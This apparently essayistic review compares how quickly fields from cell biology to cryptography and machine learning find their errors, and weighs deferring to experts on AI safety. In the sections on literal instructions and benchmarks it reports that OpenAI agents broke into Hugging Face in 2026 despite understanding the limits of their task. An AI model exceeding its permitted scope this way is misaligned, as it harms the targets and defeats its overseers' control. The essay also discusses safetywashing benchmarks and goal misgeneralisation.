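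Biologists had noticed the problem, measured it and had a reliable genetic test for it since 2001, but many didn't use the test. Horbach and Halffman blame a lack of time, money, training and common standards. Correcting old papers is harder still, because some researchers have written more than 100 affected papers. Retracting them all could ruin the career of someone who made an honest mistake, and many of the results may be sound because some experiments work the same in almost any cell. Horbach and Halffman therefore suggest attaching a notice to the papers that identifies the cells actually used.

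### A statistical error in brain imaging

A typical brain-scanning study divides the brain into more than 100,000 small cubes and runs a statistical test on each one. Early studies commonly accepted a one in 1,000 chance of a false positive in each test. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains that this could produce up to 100 falsely "active" cubes in a single study. Statisticians developed corrections for this, but *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a survey of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 in which 41 percent reported no formal correction.

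Researchers who did use a correction could still get false results. One popular method ignores single cubes and looks for clusters of neighbouring ones, on the assumption that noise rarely produces a large cluster. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues reported that several common software packages produced too many false clusters. As with the random-number fault in PyTorch, many teams could make the same mistake without doing anything unusual.

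Critics then questioned how widely the finding applied. In *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) argued that the results depend heavily on how finely researchers resample the scans beforehand, which the 2016 study hadn't examined. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered several criticisms and explored the limits of the original work. Eklund's team also had to correct its statement about how many published studies were affected. Researchers took longer to establish how much the fault mattered than to show that it existed.

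### Security flaws in open software

Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, which may help reviewers find its security flaws quickly. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 flaws in 11 well-known projects and estimated the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it.

Most flaws had no record of when they entered the code, so the team estimated this by averaging the dates when programmers had last changed the lines around each fix. On 1,171 flaws whose origin was on record, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Its estimates for individual flaws were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable. The table gives some of these averages.

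| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux (operating system kernel) | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network monitoring) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All flaws in the study | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

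These lifetimes start when the mistake was made, so much of that time passed before anyone had noticed the problem. Flaws in OpenSSL lasted seven years on average, even though it protects a large part of the world's internet traffic.

The average lifetime of the flaws that programmers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. This could be a good sign, because if programmers fix old flaws faster than they add new ones, the remaining flaws will be older. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because it should have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, but the shape stayed the same. However, Shi, Zou and colleagues concluded in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both projects became more secure as they aged. Part of the rise may also come from the age of the code, since a flaw can't be older than the program it is in.

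### Why measured delays are too short

A flaw has a measurable lifetime only after somebody finds it. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws on its first day, and that reviewers have the same chance of finding each remaining flaw every year. If a flaw lasts *m* years on average and someone examines the records after *T* years, the average lifetime of the flaws found so far will be

measured average = *m* − *T* / (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1)

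The table shows what the records would contain after five years.

| True average lifetime | Flaws found within five years | Measured average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 713 | 2.0 years |
| 10 years | 393 | 2.3 years |
| 100 years | 49 | 2.5 years |

The true averages differ by a factor of 25, but the measured ones are almost the same. The number of flaws found differs a great deal, but that helps only if one knows there were 1,000 to begin with, and in practice nobody does. The measured average also depends on how long one waits. If the true average is ten years, the measured average rises from 2.3 years after five years to 4.2 years after ten, even though the reviewers' ability hasn't changed.

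The average of 4.1 years in the software study covers only flaws that someone eventually found, so the average for all flaws must be longer by an unknown amount. Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when they measure how long patients survive, because they know which patients are still alive when the study ends and can allow for them. Software researchers can't do the same for flaws nobody has found. Language models have been in wide use for only a few years, so records of corrected oversights would make the delay look short however long it really is.

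The studies of medical reversals largely avoid this difficulty because they start from tests of established practices and count how many failed. They leave out practices that nobody has tested, but researchers can at least list those.

### Two cases from 2026

Complexity theory studies how much computing time different problems need. One of its standard problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether any setting of a group of switches satisfies every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so ten switches give about 1,000 and each further switch doubles the number.

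Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, according to a Chinese news report (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). The hypothesis is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed number *c* above zero. Theorists used it, and a stronger version, to argue that many other problems are hard. In February 2026, for example, Chia, Hasegawa and colleagues showed that if the stronger version is true, an ordinary computer needs nearly 2ⁿ steps for a central problem in quantum physics (*Fine-Grained Complexity for Quantum Problems from Size-Preserving Circuit-to-Hamiltonian Constructions*).

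On 26 October an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), who write a blog on complexity theory, called this the week's "big news". Aaronson (2026) gives the new method's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, but only slightly, since going from a thousand switches to a trillion only doubles √log *n*. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold.

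Theorists relied on a false assumption for 27 years, but they always said that it was an assumption. Chia and colleagues' theorem still correctly states what would follow if the strong version were true, but it no longer gives any reason to think that the quantum problem is so hard. Readers can see which papers have lost their support because those papers name the hypothesis, whereas a biologist reading about ALVA-31 has no such warning. Impagliazzo and Paturi joined the outside team that checked the refutation, although Impagliazzo described OpenAI's first version of the proof as completely unreadable.

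The other case concerns digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. In 2022 NIST, the American standards agency, asked for new signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, working with one researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

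Breaking the smallest version of HAWK was supposed to take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Anthropic describes this as halving the strength of the keys, because HAWK would need keys twice as large to give the same protection. The larger versions are still impractical to break. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK depends on. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but they left open whether anyone could find one in HAWK, and reviewers hadn't answered that question after two years.

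Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the error harmed no users. NIST publishes its candidates so that outsiders can attack them before they go into use, and an attack that took an hour on a laptop had earlier broken another candidate, SIKE. Leiden University announced the HAWK result openly in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), even though its own researchers had helped design HAWK. Designers in this field expect attacks, so losing a candidate is less embarrassing than it would be elsewhere.

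Anthropic also tested AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. At first the model stopped searching, and its output gave the reason that AES was the most studied cipher of its kind and nothing easy was left to find. After a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one of its type. The attack works only on a weakened version with seven rounds of encryption instead of ten. The full cipher is still unbroken, so past scrutiny was a good reason to trust it, but that scrutiny didn't justify ending the search for better attacks.

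### Alarms that proved false

False alarms are harder to count than missed failures. Hansen and Tickner took their figure of four confirmed false alarms out of 88 from an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The four were fears about swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of American maize. The article concludes that the risk of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

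Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the article's attempt to count false alarms but argued that its criteria made them hard to find. According to Cox, the article classified some risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and it took assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. If Cox is right, some of the "real" risks should have counted as undecided or as false alarms.

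The number of false alarms also depends on how the undecided cases turn out. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if scientists had at least "high confidence" that there was no harm, which they define as 67 percent or more. Evidence of safety that strong is rare. They note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. About a third of the 88 cases, or roughly 29, were undecided. If all of them turned out to be harmless, which is an extreme assumption, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38 percent of the list.

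The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable and still do harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Flu pandemics had killed about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and 33,000 in 1968. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came and the campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Judging by the minutes, the committee never really discussed this, though some members reportedly rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. Storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm, but if the epidemic had been real, the delay could have led to many deaths.

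### Why some fields find their errors sooner

The next table compares the fields on three factors that could affect how long an error lasts. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Field | Speed of feedback | Independent checking | Cost of admitting an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Slow, because a good trial can take years | Strong where public funders pay for trials | High for doctors and manufacturers who rely on the treatment |
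| Cell biology | Fast with a genetic test, but experiments on the wrong cells can seem to work | Patchy, since many researchers skip the test | High for someone with many affected papers |
| Brain imaging | Slow, because researchers rarely know the right answer for a scan | Statisticians tested the shared software | Moderate, since some old studies need a new analysis |
| Open software | Slow until someone finds or exploits a flaw | Open to anyone | Low, because fixing flaws is routine |
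| Cryptography | Fast once someone has a working attack | Outsiders attack candidates before use | Low before a scheme is in use, much higher afterwards |
| Complexity theory | Fast once someone has a proof | Outside experts and proof-checking software | Low, because papers state their assumptions |

No single column explains the delays. Cell biologists have a quick and decisive test, but mislabelled cells have stayed in use for decades, partly because researchers have a lot to lose by admitting the mistake and nobody has to run the test. Programmers routinely fix security flaws, but finding them often takes years. The HAWK scheme had all three advantages and still passed two rounds of review with a serious weakness. It was found during the process, before anyone depended on the scheme.

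Machine learning has failures like those in both cryptography and cell biology. A successful attack on a defence is as clear as a successful attack on a signature scheme, but machine learning conferences have often published defences before anyone outside the original team had attacked them. A badly tuned baseline or a leaked test set is more like a mislabelled cell line, because the experiment still runs normally and produces plausible numbers.

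## Concerns that machine learning resolved or that proved smaller than feared

Lists of machine learning's oversights leave out the concerns that the field handled well or that turned out to be minor. For example, someone who had trusted the field about test set reuse would have been mostly right, although nobody had good evidence for that until 2019.

### Reusing the same test set

According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers are supposed to keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of their work. In practice, they tested models on the same few image collections for years, kept whatever scored well and built on it. They might have been gradually fitting their models to the quirks of those images, which is called adaptive overfitting.

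Suppose 1,000 models answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions by guessing. Each has a true accuracy of 50 percent, and the luckiest will score about 51.6 percent, only slightly above its true accuracy. But someone who sees all the scores can reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50 percent, then let all 1,000 models vote on each question. The vote will score about 60 percent on this test but 50 percent on a new one.

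Contamination, in which the model trains on the test questions, is a different problem from reusing a test set. Reuse leaks much less information, because researchers get only a score for each attempt, and that score affects the model only through their decisions about what to try next.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for adaptive overfitting by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They took pictures from the same sources as the originals and gave the labellers the same instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research on 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

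| Model | CIFAR-10, old test | CIFAR-10, new test | ImageNet, old test | ImageNet, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the old test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| A widely used network (ResNet) | 93.5% | 85.2% | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| An older method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When models were allowed five guesses per ImageNet picture, the best model's accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, which is equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

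But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the results closely followed this line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

As scores on the old test rose from 90 to 95 percent, scores on the new one rose from about 79 to 88 percent. Later models thus gained more on the new test than on the old one, whereas they would have gained less if researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures.

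Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they recorded how many of the paid labellers had picked each picture as an example of its class, and used this to make three correctly labelled versions of the new test. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old test on the version that matched the original most closely, and 2.1 points above it on the version with the pictures labellers picked most often. People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 pictures as on the old ones, so the extra difficulty seems to have affected only the models. Adversarial training didn't help, since a CIFAR-10 model trained that way fell almost exactly on the same line relating old and new accuracy as the other models.

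Reusing the test set might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Kaggle competitions provide a better test of this because their public and final scores come from two parts of the same test set, usually split at random. If the split is random, neither part is harder, so a consistent gap between the two scores would point to overfitting.

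In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions, one with more than 35,000 submissions. In most of them, scores on the public leaderboard, which entrants could check repeatedly, nearly matched scores on the final test set. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but it typically raised the public score by less than one percentage point.

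Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps. One of the five had a split that wasn't random, and the other four had very little test data. For example, one test set had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

Nobody knows exactly why reusing test sets did so little damage. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may try models too similar to one another to fit the test set in many different ways, or that researchers may respond only to clear improvements and so learn little about individual test pictures. Their data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

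The result surprised people in the field, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its own authors as "deeply surprised" by it. The problem is partly real, though. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a related risk, that a program searching for the best settings will choose ones that only look good on the data used for the search. It found no such effect in about 60 percent of runs and at least some in the rest. An error of one point also matters when a new method is reported to be one point better than an old one.

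Researchers were right to keep using their test sets, though they did so against the advice of their own textbooks and without strong evidence that it was safe. Checking whether it was safe also exposed a more serious weakness, which is that a small and innocent difference in how people choose pictures can lower a model's accuracy by more than ten points.

### Instructions taken too literally

A much older fear is that a machine will follow an instruction literally, with disastrous results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes a well-known version that compares such a machine to the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you asked for, not what you wanted". An instruction mentions only a few of the things people care about, and a system that pursues those as hard as it can may sacrifice everything else, such as a vase in the path of a cleaning robot.

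Language models have made one version of this fear look much less serious. If someone asks a current chatbot how a robot should clean a room quickly, it can work out that the robot shouldn't break a vase, even though the question didn't mention one. No programmer had to write a rule about vases, because the model learned from human writing what people usually want.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that GPT-4's abilities should lead some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to change their views. On Barnett's reading, part of the original problem was to specify human values in a form that a computer could use to judge outcomes roughly as people would. GPT-4 could apparently do this well enough to answer ordinary moral questions, so that part had turned out easier than expected. Barnett did not claim that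 MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand human values, and warned readers at the top of the post against that interpretation. The argument also did not depend on GPT-4 caring about those values.

On the opposing reading, the hard part was always making a system act on human values. A very intelligent machine would know what people want, just as a fraudster knows what the victim wants, but knowing this wouldn't give it the right aims. A description of human values that is good enough for a chatbot might also fail if a far more powerful system pursued it single-mindedly. One participant in the debate thought this would bring back the literal genie problem in another form. The curve that Gao's group measured shows the same kind of failure on a small scale, where selecting answers by an imitation of human judgement helped at first and then did harm.

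Another participant explained why Barnett's point still matters. In 2007, people who worried about this thought that only a superintelligent machine could work out what humans value, and that such a machine would be too dangerous to ask. By 2023, a fairly safe system could give a usable approximation of those values. That is progress even if nobody yet knows how to build the approximation into a more powerful system's aims.

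For ordinary requests, the fear that machines won't understand what people mean has proved much smaller than it seemed, but the fear that they will understand and do something else has not. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are evidence for both points, because they understood the limits of their task and ignored them. "AI takes instructions too literally" can refer to either fear, so someone who hears that the field has dealt with it needs to know which one the speaker means.

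### A fix for overconfidence that no longer covers the problem

Image classifiers usually give a confidence with each answer. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Calibration matters to a doctor deciding which of a program's answers to check.

Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that calibration had become worse as networks became more accurate. They also found that a very simple method, temperature scaling, was often the most effective remedy. A network first gives each possible label a score, *z*, and a standard formula turns these scores into confidences. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, *T*, before applying the formula:

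confidence in label *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*) + … + e^(*z*ₙ/*T*))

In this made-up example, a network scores a picture 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox".

| Label | Score | Confidence when *T* = 1 | Confidence when *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 94% | 74% |
| Dog | 1 | 5% | 16% |
| Fox | 0 | 2% | 10% |

If the network is right only about 74 percent of the time when its confidence is 94 percent, *T* = 2 corrects the mismatch. The developer chooses *T* after training, using examples the network hasn't trained on. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so the network still answers "cat" and its accuracy stays the same.

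Machine learning researchers addressed this concern quickly. The 2017 paper measured the problem and tested a fix that takes one number, *T*, and a few lines of code. Other researchers then used the method in their own experiments, and *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes it as popular and widely adopted. A known limit is that the best *T* for one source of pictures may be wrong for another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

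The systems then changed from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, to language models, which write an answer a piece at a time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, but the same fact can be stated in many ways, so these probabilities don't directly give the model's confidence that the fact is true. Most users see only the finished text, so they need text that expresses uncertainty when the model lacks the answer, and changing *T* doesn't train the model to write it.

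Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly in September and had a hallucination rate of 51 percent. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 19 wrongly and leave about 18 unanswered. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent, so it would answer only seven or eight wrongly.

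In October the firm removed some questions, added new ones and corrected others (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the September figures aren't directly comparable with later ones. The next table uses the revised questions. Its rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The middle column gives each model's score on the firm's index of general ability.

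| Model | General ability | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining questions it could have answered correctly, and Argon seems to do this to some extent. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon, while its hallucination rate rose from 4 to 11 percent. But excess caution can't be the whole explanation, because Carbon combines a low rate with some of the best results on the test. Google has evidently found a way to make a leading model decline questions it can't answer correctly much more often.

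Progress at OpenAI has been uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50 percent, but the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was 59 percent. The field fixed overconfidence in image classifiers in 2017, but it has not fixed it in the systems that most people now use.

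### Which problems shrink as models improve

Misunderstood requests became rarer largely because models became more capable, while hallucination rates have not followed general ability in the same way. Ren and colleagues developed a method for telling such cases apart. They took 26 chat models and combined their results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into a single score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. Then they ranked the models by general ability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

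correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. This form of the formula assumes no ties. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Ren and colleagues tested two benchmarks that researchers often use to measure alignment, or how well a system follows people's wishes. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.62. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The two alignment benchmarks correlated about as strongly with the amount of computation used in training (0.80 and 0.62, respectively).

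A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher alignment score and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Not every safety benchmark rises with ability, and they found it hard to predict which ones do without measuring them. They count a correlation with ability below 0.40 as low.

A high correlation between a benchmark and general capabilities is a reason to expect ordinary progress to deal with whatever the benchmark measures. Companies are already trying to make their models more capable, so the score will probably rise even if nobody works on it specifically. An outsider would then probably make more difference by working on another problem.

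The hallucination rates are a rough example of the opposite result. If the lowest rate counts as the safest, the five models in the table rank first to fifth on ability and fifth, second, third, fourth and first on safety. The sum of *d*² is 16 + 16 = 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and leaving out Argon changes the figure to −0.2. But these numbers don't support the idea that hallucination disappears by itself as models improve.

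The correlation is not sufficient evidence on its own. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, in which case the score might stop rising if they stopped that work. This can't fully explain the MT-Bench result, since Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.64 among base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chatbots. The correlation also depends only on how the models rank. It would be 1 if the failure rate fell steadily from 50 percent in the weakest model to 40 percent in the strongest, even if a 40 percent failure rate were disastrous.

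A benchmark may also fail to measure what people are worried about. Many alignment researchers distinguish between what a system can do and how easily people can direct it, and they warn that a system in a new situation might keep its abilities but not its intended goals. Ren and colleagues reply that many such distinctions make no difference on standard benchmarks. That is a good criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the distinctions are meaningless. Ren and colleagues themselves say that if dangerous exceptions persist as models become more capable, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The models that broke into Hugging Face were among the most capable of their time, and they would probably have scored very well on a test of which answers people prefer.

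## Arguments for and against deferring to a field

Few people who hear that researchers are dealing with a problem can attack the proposed defences or build new test sets themselves. Most have to decide how far to defer, which means accepting a field's judgment instead of examining the question themselves. Almost everyone defers to experts about the safety of bridges and antibiotics. Whether deferring is as sensible for AI safety depends on how the field reached its judgment, which a layperson can sometimes find out.

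### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson can look at each expert's arguments, credentials, interests and track record, and at how many other experts are on each side.

A layperson will find most of the arguments too technical to judge, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though a practised debater can give the same impression.

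Counting experts is less useful than it seems, because some of them may be repeating others. Suppose a safety method is as likely to work as not, and an expert who examines it will endorse it 80 percent of the time if it works and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. One endorsement doubles the odds, which raises the probability that it works from 50 to 67 percent. Ten experts who examine it independently and all endorse it would double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1. If nine of them just trust the first, the probability stays at 67 percent. Goldman derives the general condition from Bayes' rule. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if

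P(second agrees, given that the first is right) > P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

The machine learning researcher who assumed for years that colleagues "must have good reasons not to be worried" failed this condition, because the researcher would have been just as unworried if the colleagues had no good reasons.

As an example of how interests may bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise without bias, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a layperson to detect, because the other experts they might consult have it too.

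Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know whether the astronomers were right. Claims about machine learning can become checkable in the same way. When an outsider breaks a defence, a layperson can see that the model has labelled a cat as a dog.

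Machine learning's record varies too much between kinds of claim to be judged as a whole. Only two of 44 published defences held in the large re-tests, so an inventor's claim that a new defence works deserves little trust by itself. But researchers who kept reusing their test sets turned out to be mostly right to do so.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling technical disputes for themselves, but is more doubtful than he is about what they can do instead. The objection has some force for a juror, who can't look up a witness's past predictions, but less in machine learning, where researchers often publish their code and data, so others can test their claims.

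### When experience makes judgment reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions are excellent. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the two psychologists found that they agreed on most points. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had a good chance to learn them through quick, clear feedback.

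Fire commanders meet both conditions. A building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires has learned the signs. Stock pickers fail the first, because any reliable public cue would already be in the price. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters, in which experts did no better at long-term prediction than newspaper readers.

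People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early 20th century, a doctor was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A contaminated benchmark has a similar but milder effect, because its high scores reinforce a developer's confidence whether or not the model has improved.

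People feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one, so their confidence is no guide to whether the intuition is right. Most professionals also have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail.

A machine learning researcher who has trained hundreds of networks probably has good instincts about whether a change will lower the error rate, because each experiment gives an answer within hours or days. It is harder to develop such instincts about whether a defence will survive a determined attacker, because the inventor gets no feedback until somebody attacks it. Nobody has had any practice at judging how systems much more capable than today's will behave, so on that question the instincts of a famous researcher or a critic of the field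 may be worth little more than anyone else's.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply only to intuitive judgments. A proof or a well-designed experiment can be sound even if the person who produced it has poor intuition. One way to use their test is therefore to ask whether the claim "that won't be a problem" comes from an experiment or from someone's impression.

### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for almost complete deference. On this view, you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge, and much less than an expert's.

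The argument for deferring starts with two people who are equally good at identifying trees. After comparing all their evidence, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60 percent. Adam knows everything the outsider knows about their abilities, so he should also move to 60 percent, however convincing he finds the shape of the leaves. Averaging helps more as the number of people grows. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses typically has one tenth the error of a single guess.

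That independence is easy to lose. A comment on the forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes people who guess a cow's weight one after another, each using the rule

guess = *D* × average guess so far + (1 − *D*) × own observation

The commenter's simulations showed that the crowd reaches the right answer more slowly as *D*, the amount of deference, increases. If *D* is 90 percent and the first person relies only on an observation, that person's guess still makes up about 66 percent of the average after 100 people. The average then has about two thirds of the error of a single guess, instead of the tenth it would have without deference. Lewis recognises this danger and suggests that people keep two estimates, one based on their own evidence and one that also takes account of everyone else's opinion, and that they usually tell others the first and act on the second.

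Lewis's strongest argument is against people who reject experts because the experts are biased. He asks them, "How are you better?" A layperson is free of the pressure to publish, which may distort researchers' views, but the researchers still know far more. Lewis argues that even in psychology before its replication crisis, a published finding was more likely to be true than a hypothesis picked at random. A critic who accuses a field of wishful thinking may also be just as prone to it.

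Deferring to experts makes sense only if they have considered the question. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns a simple argument against the minimum wage and thinks it settles the matter. In one poll, 38 leading economists were split on the subject, and they obviously knew the simple argument, so they must have known something else as well. By contrast, most of the machine learning researchers in Field's survey had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", so a critic can't assume that the field has considered this argument for worrying about advanced AI and found a flaw in it.

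Lewis allows for something like this by distinguishing a gap in expertise from an error. Public health experts, for example, know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine on its own. Where there is such a gap, an outsider may fairly quickly come to know as much as the experts. The claim that experts studied a question closely and got it wrong needs much stronger evidence.

It can also be unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. Someone asking about the dangers of advanced AI has to choose between machine learning researchers in general, most of whom have not specialised in the question, and safety researchers, many of whom took up the work because they were already worried. Lewis describes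 the same problem with philosophers of religion. They have spent the most time on arguments about God and mostly believe in God, but believers are probably more likely to enter the field.

Someone who defers to a field will also be slow to notice when it is wrong. Lewis accepts this drawback because he thinks mavericks are wrong more often than right. That is plausible but hard to verify, since people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. He also thinks somebody should investigate unpopular ideas, even if each is probably mistaken, because otherwise nobody would discover the experts' errors. So someone who follows Lewis could believe that a safety concern is probably unfounded and still spend a year checking it.

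### When incentives leave a problem unsolved

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) partly to oppose this kind of modesty. He argues that we should trust a group's results only on what its members compete for. Thousands of well-informed people try to profit from errors in share prices, so an amateur is unlikely to find one. House prices can stay too high even when many people know it, because there is no practical way to bet against a particular house.

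He then imagines a field whose researchers will take any project that promises two citations per day of work, and whose funders will pay for anything that brings them enough prestige. A project that would do enormous good but bring neither citations nor prestige won't happen, even if everybody knows about it. One public-spirited researcher or funder can't make it happen alone, because the project needs both.

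Yudkowsky's own example is his wife's winter depression, for which the standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. He looked for studies of much brighter light throughout the home, found none, and put up more than 100 bulbs. She mostly recovered. A single case without a control group is weak evidence that the bulbs caused her recovery. He also thought there was a nearly even chance that some researcher had already tested the idea, so it is a shaky example of something science had overlooked.

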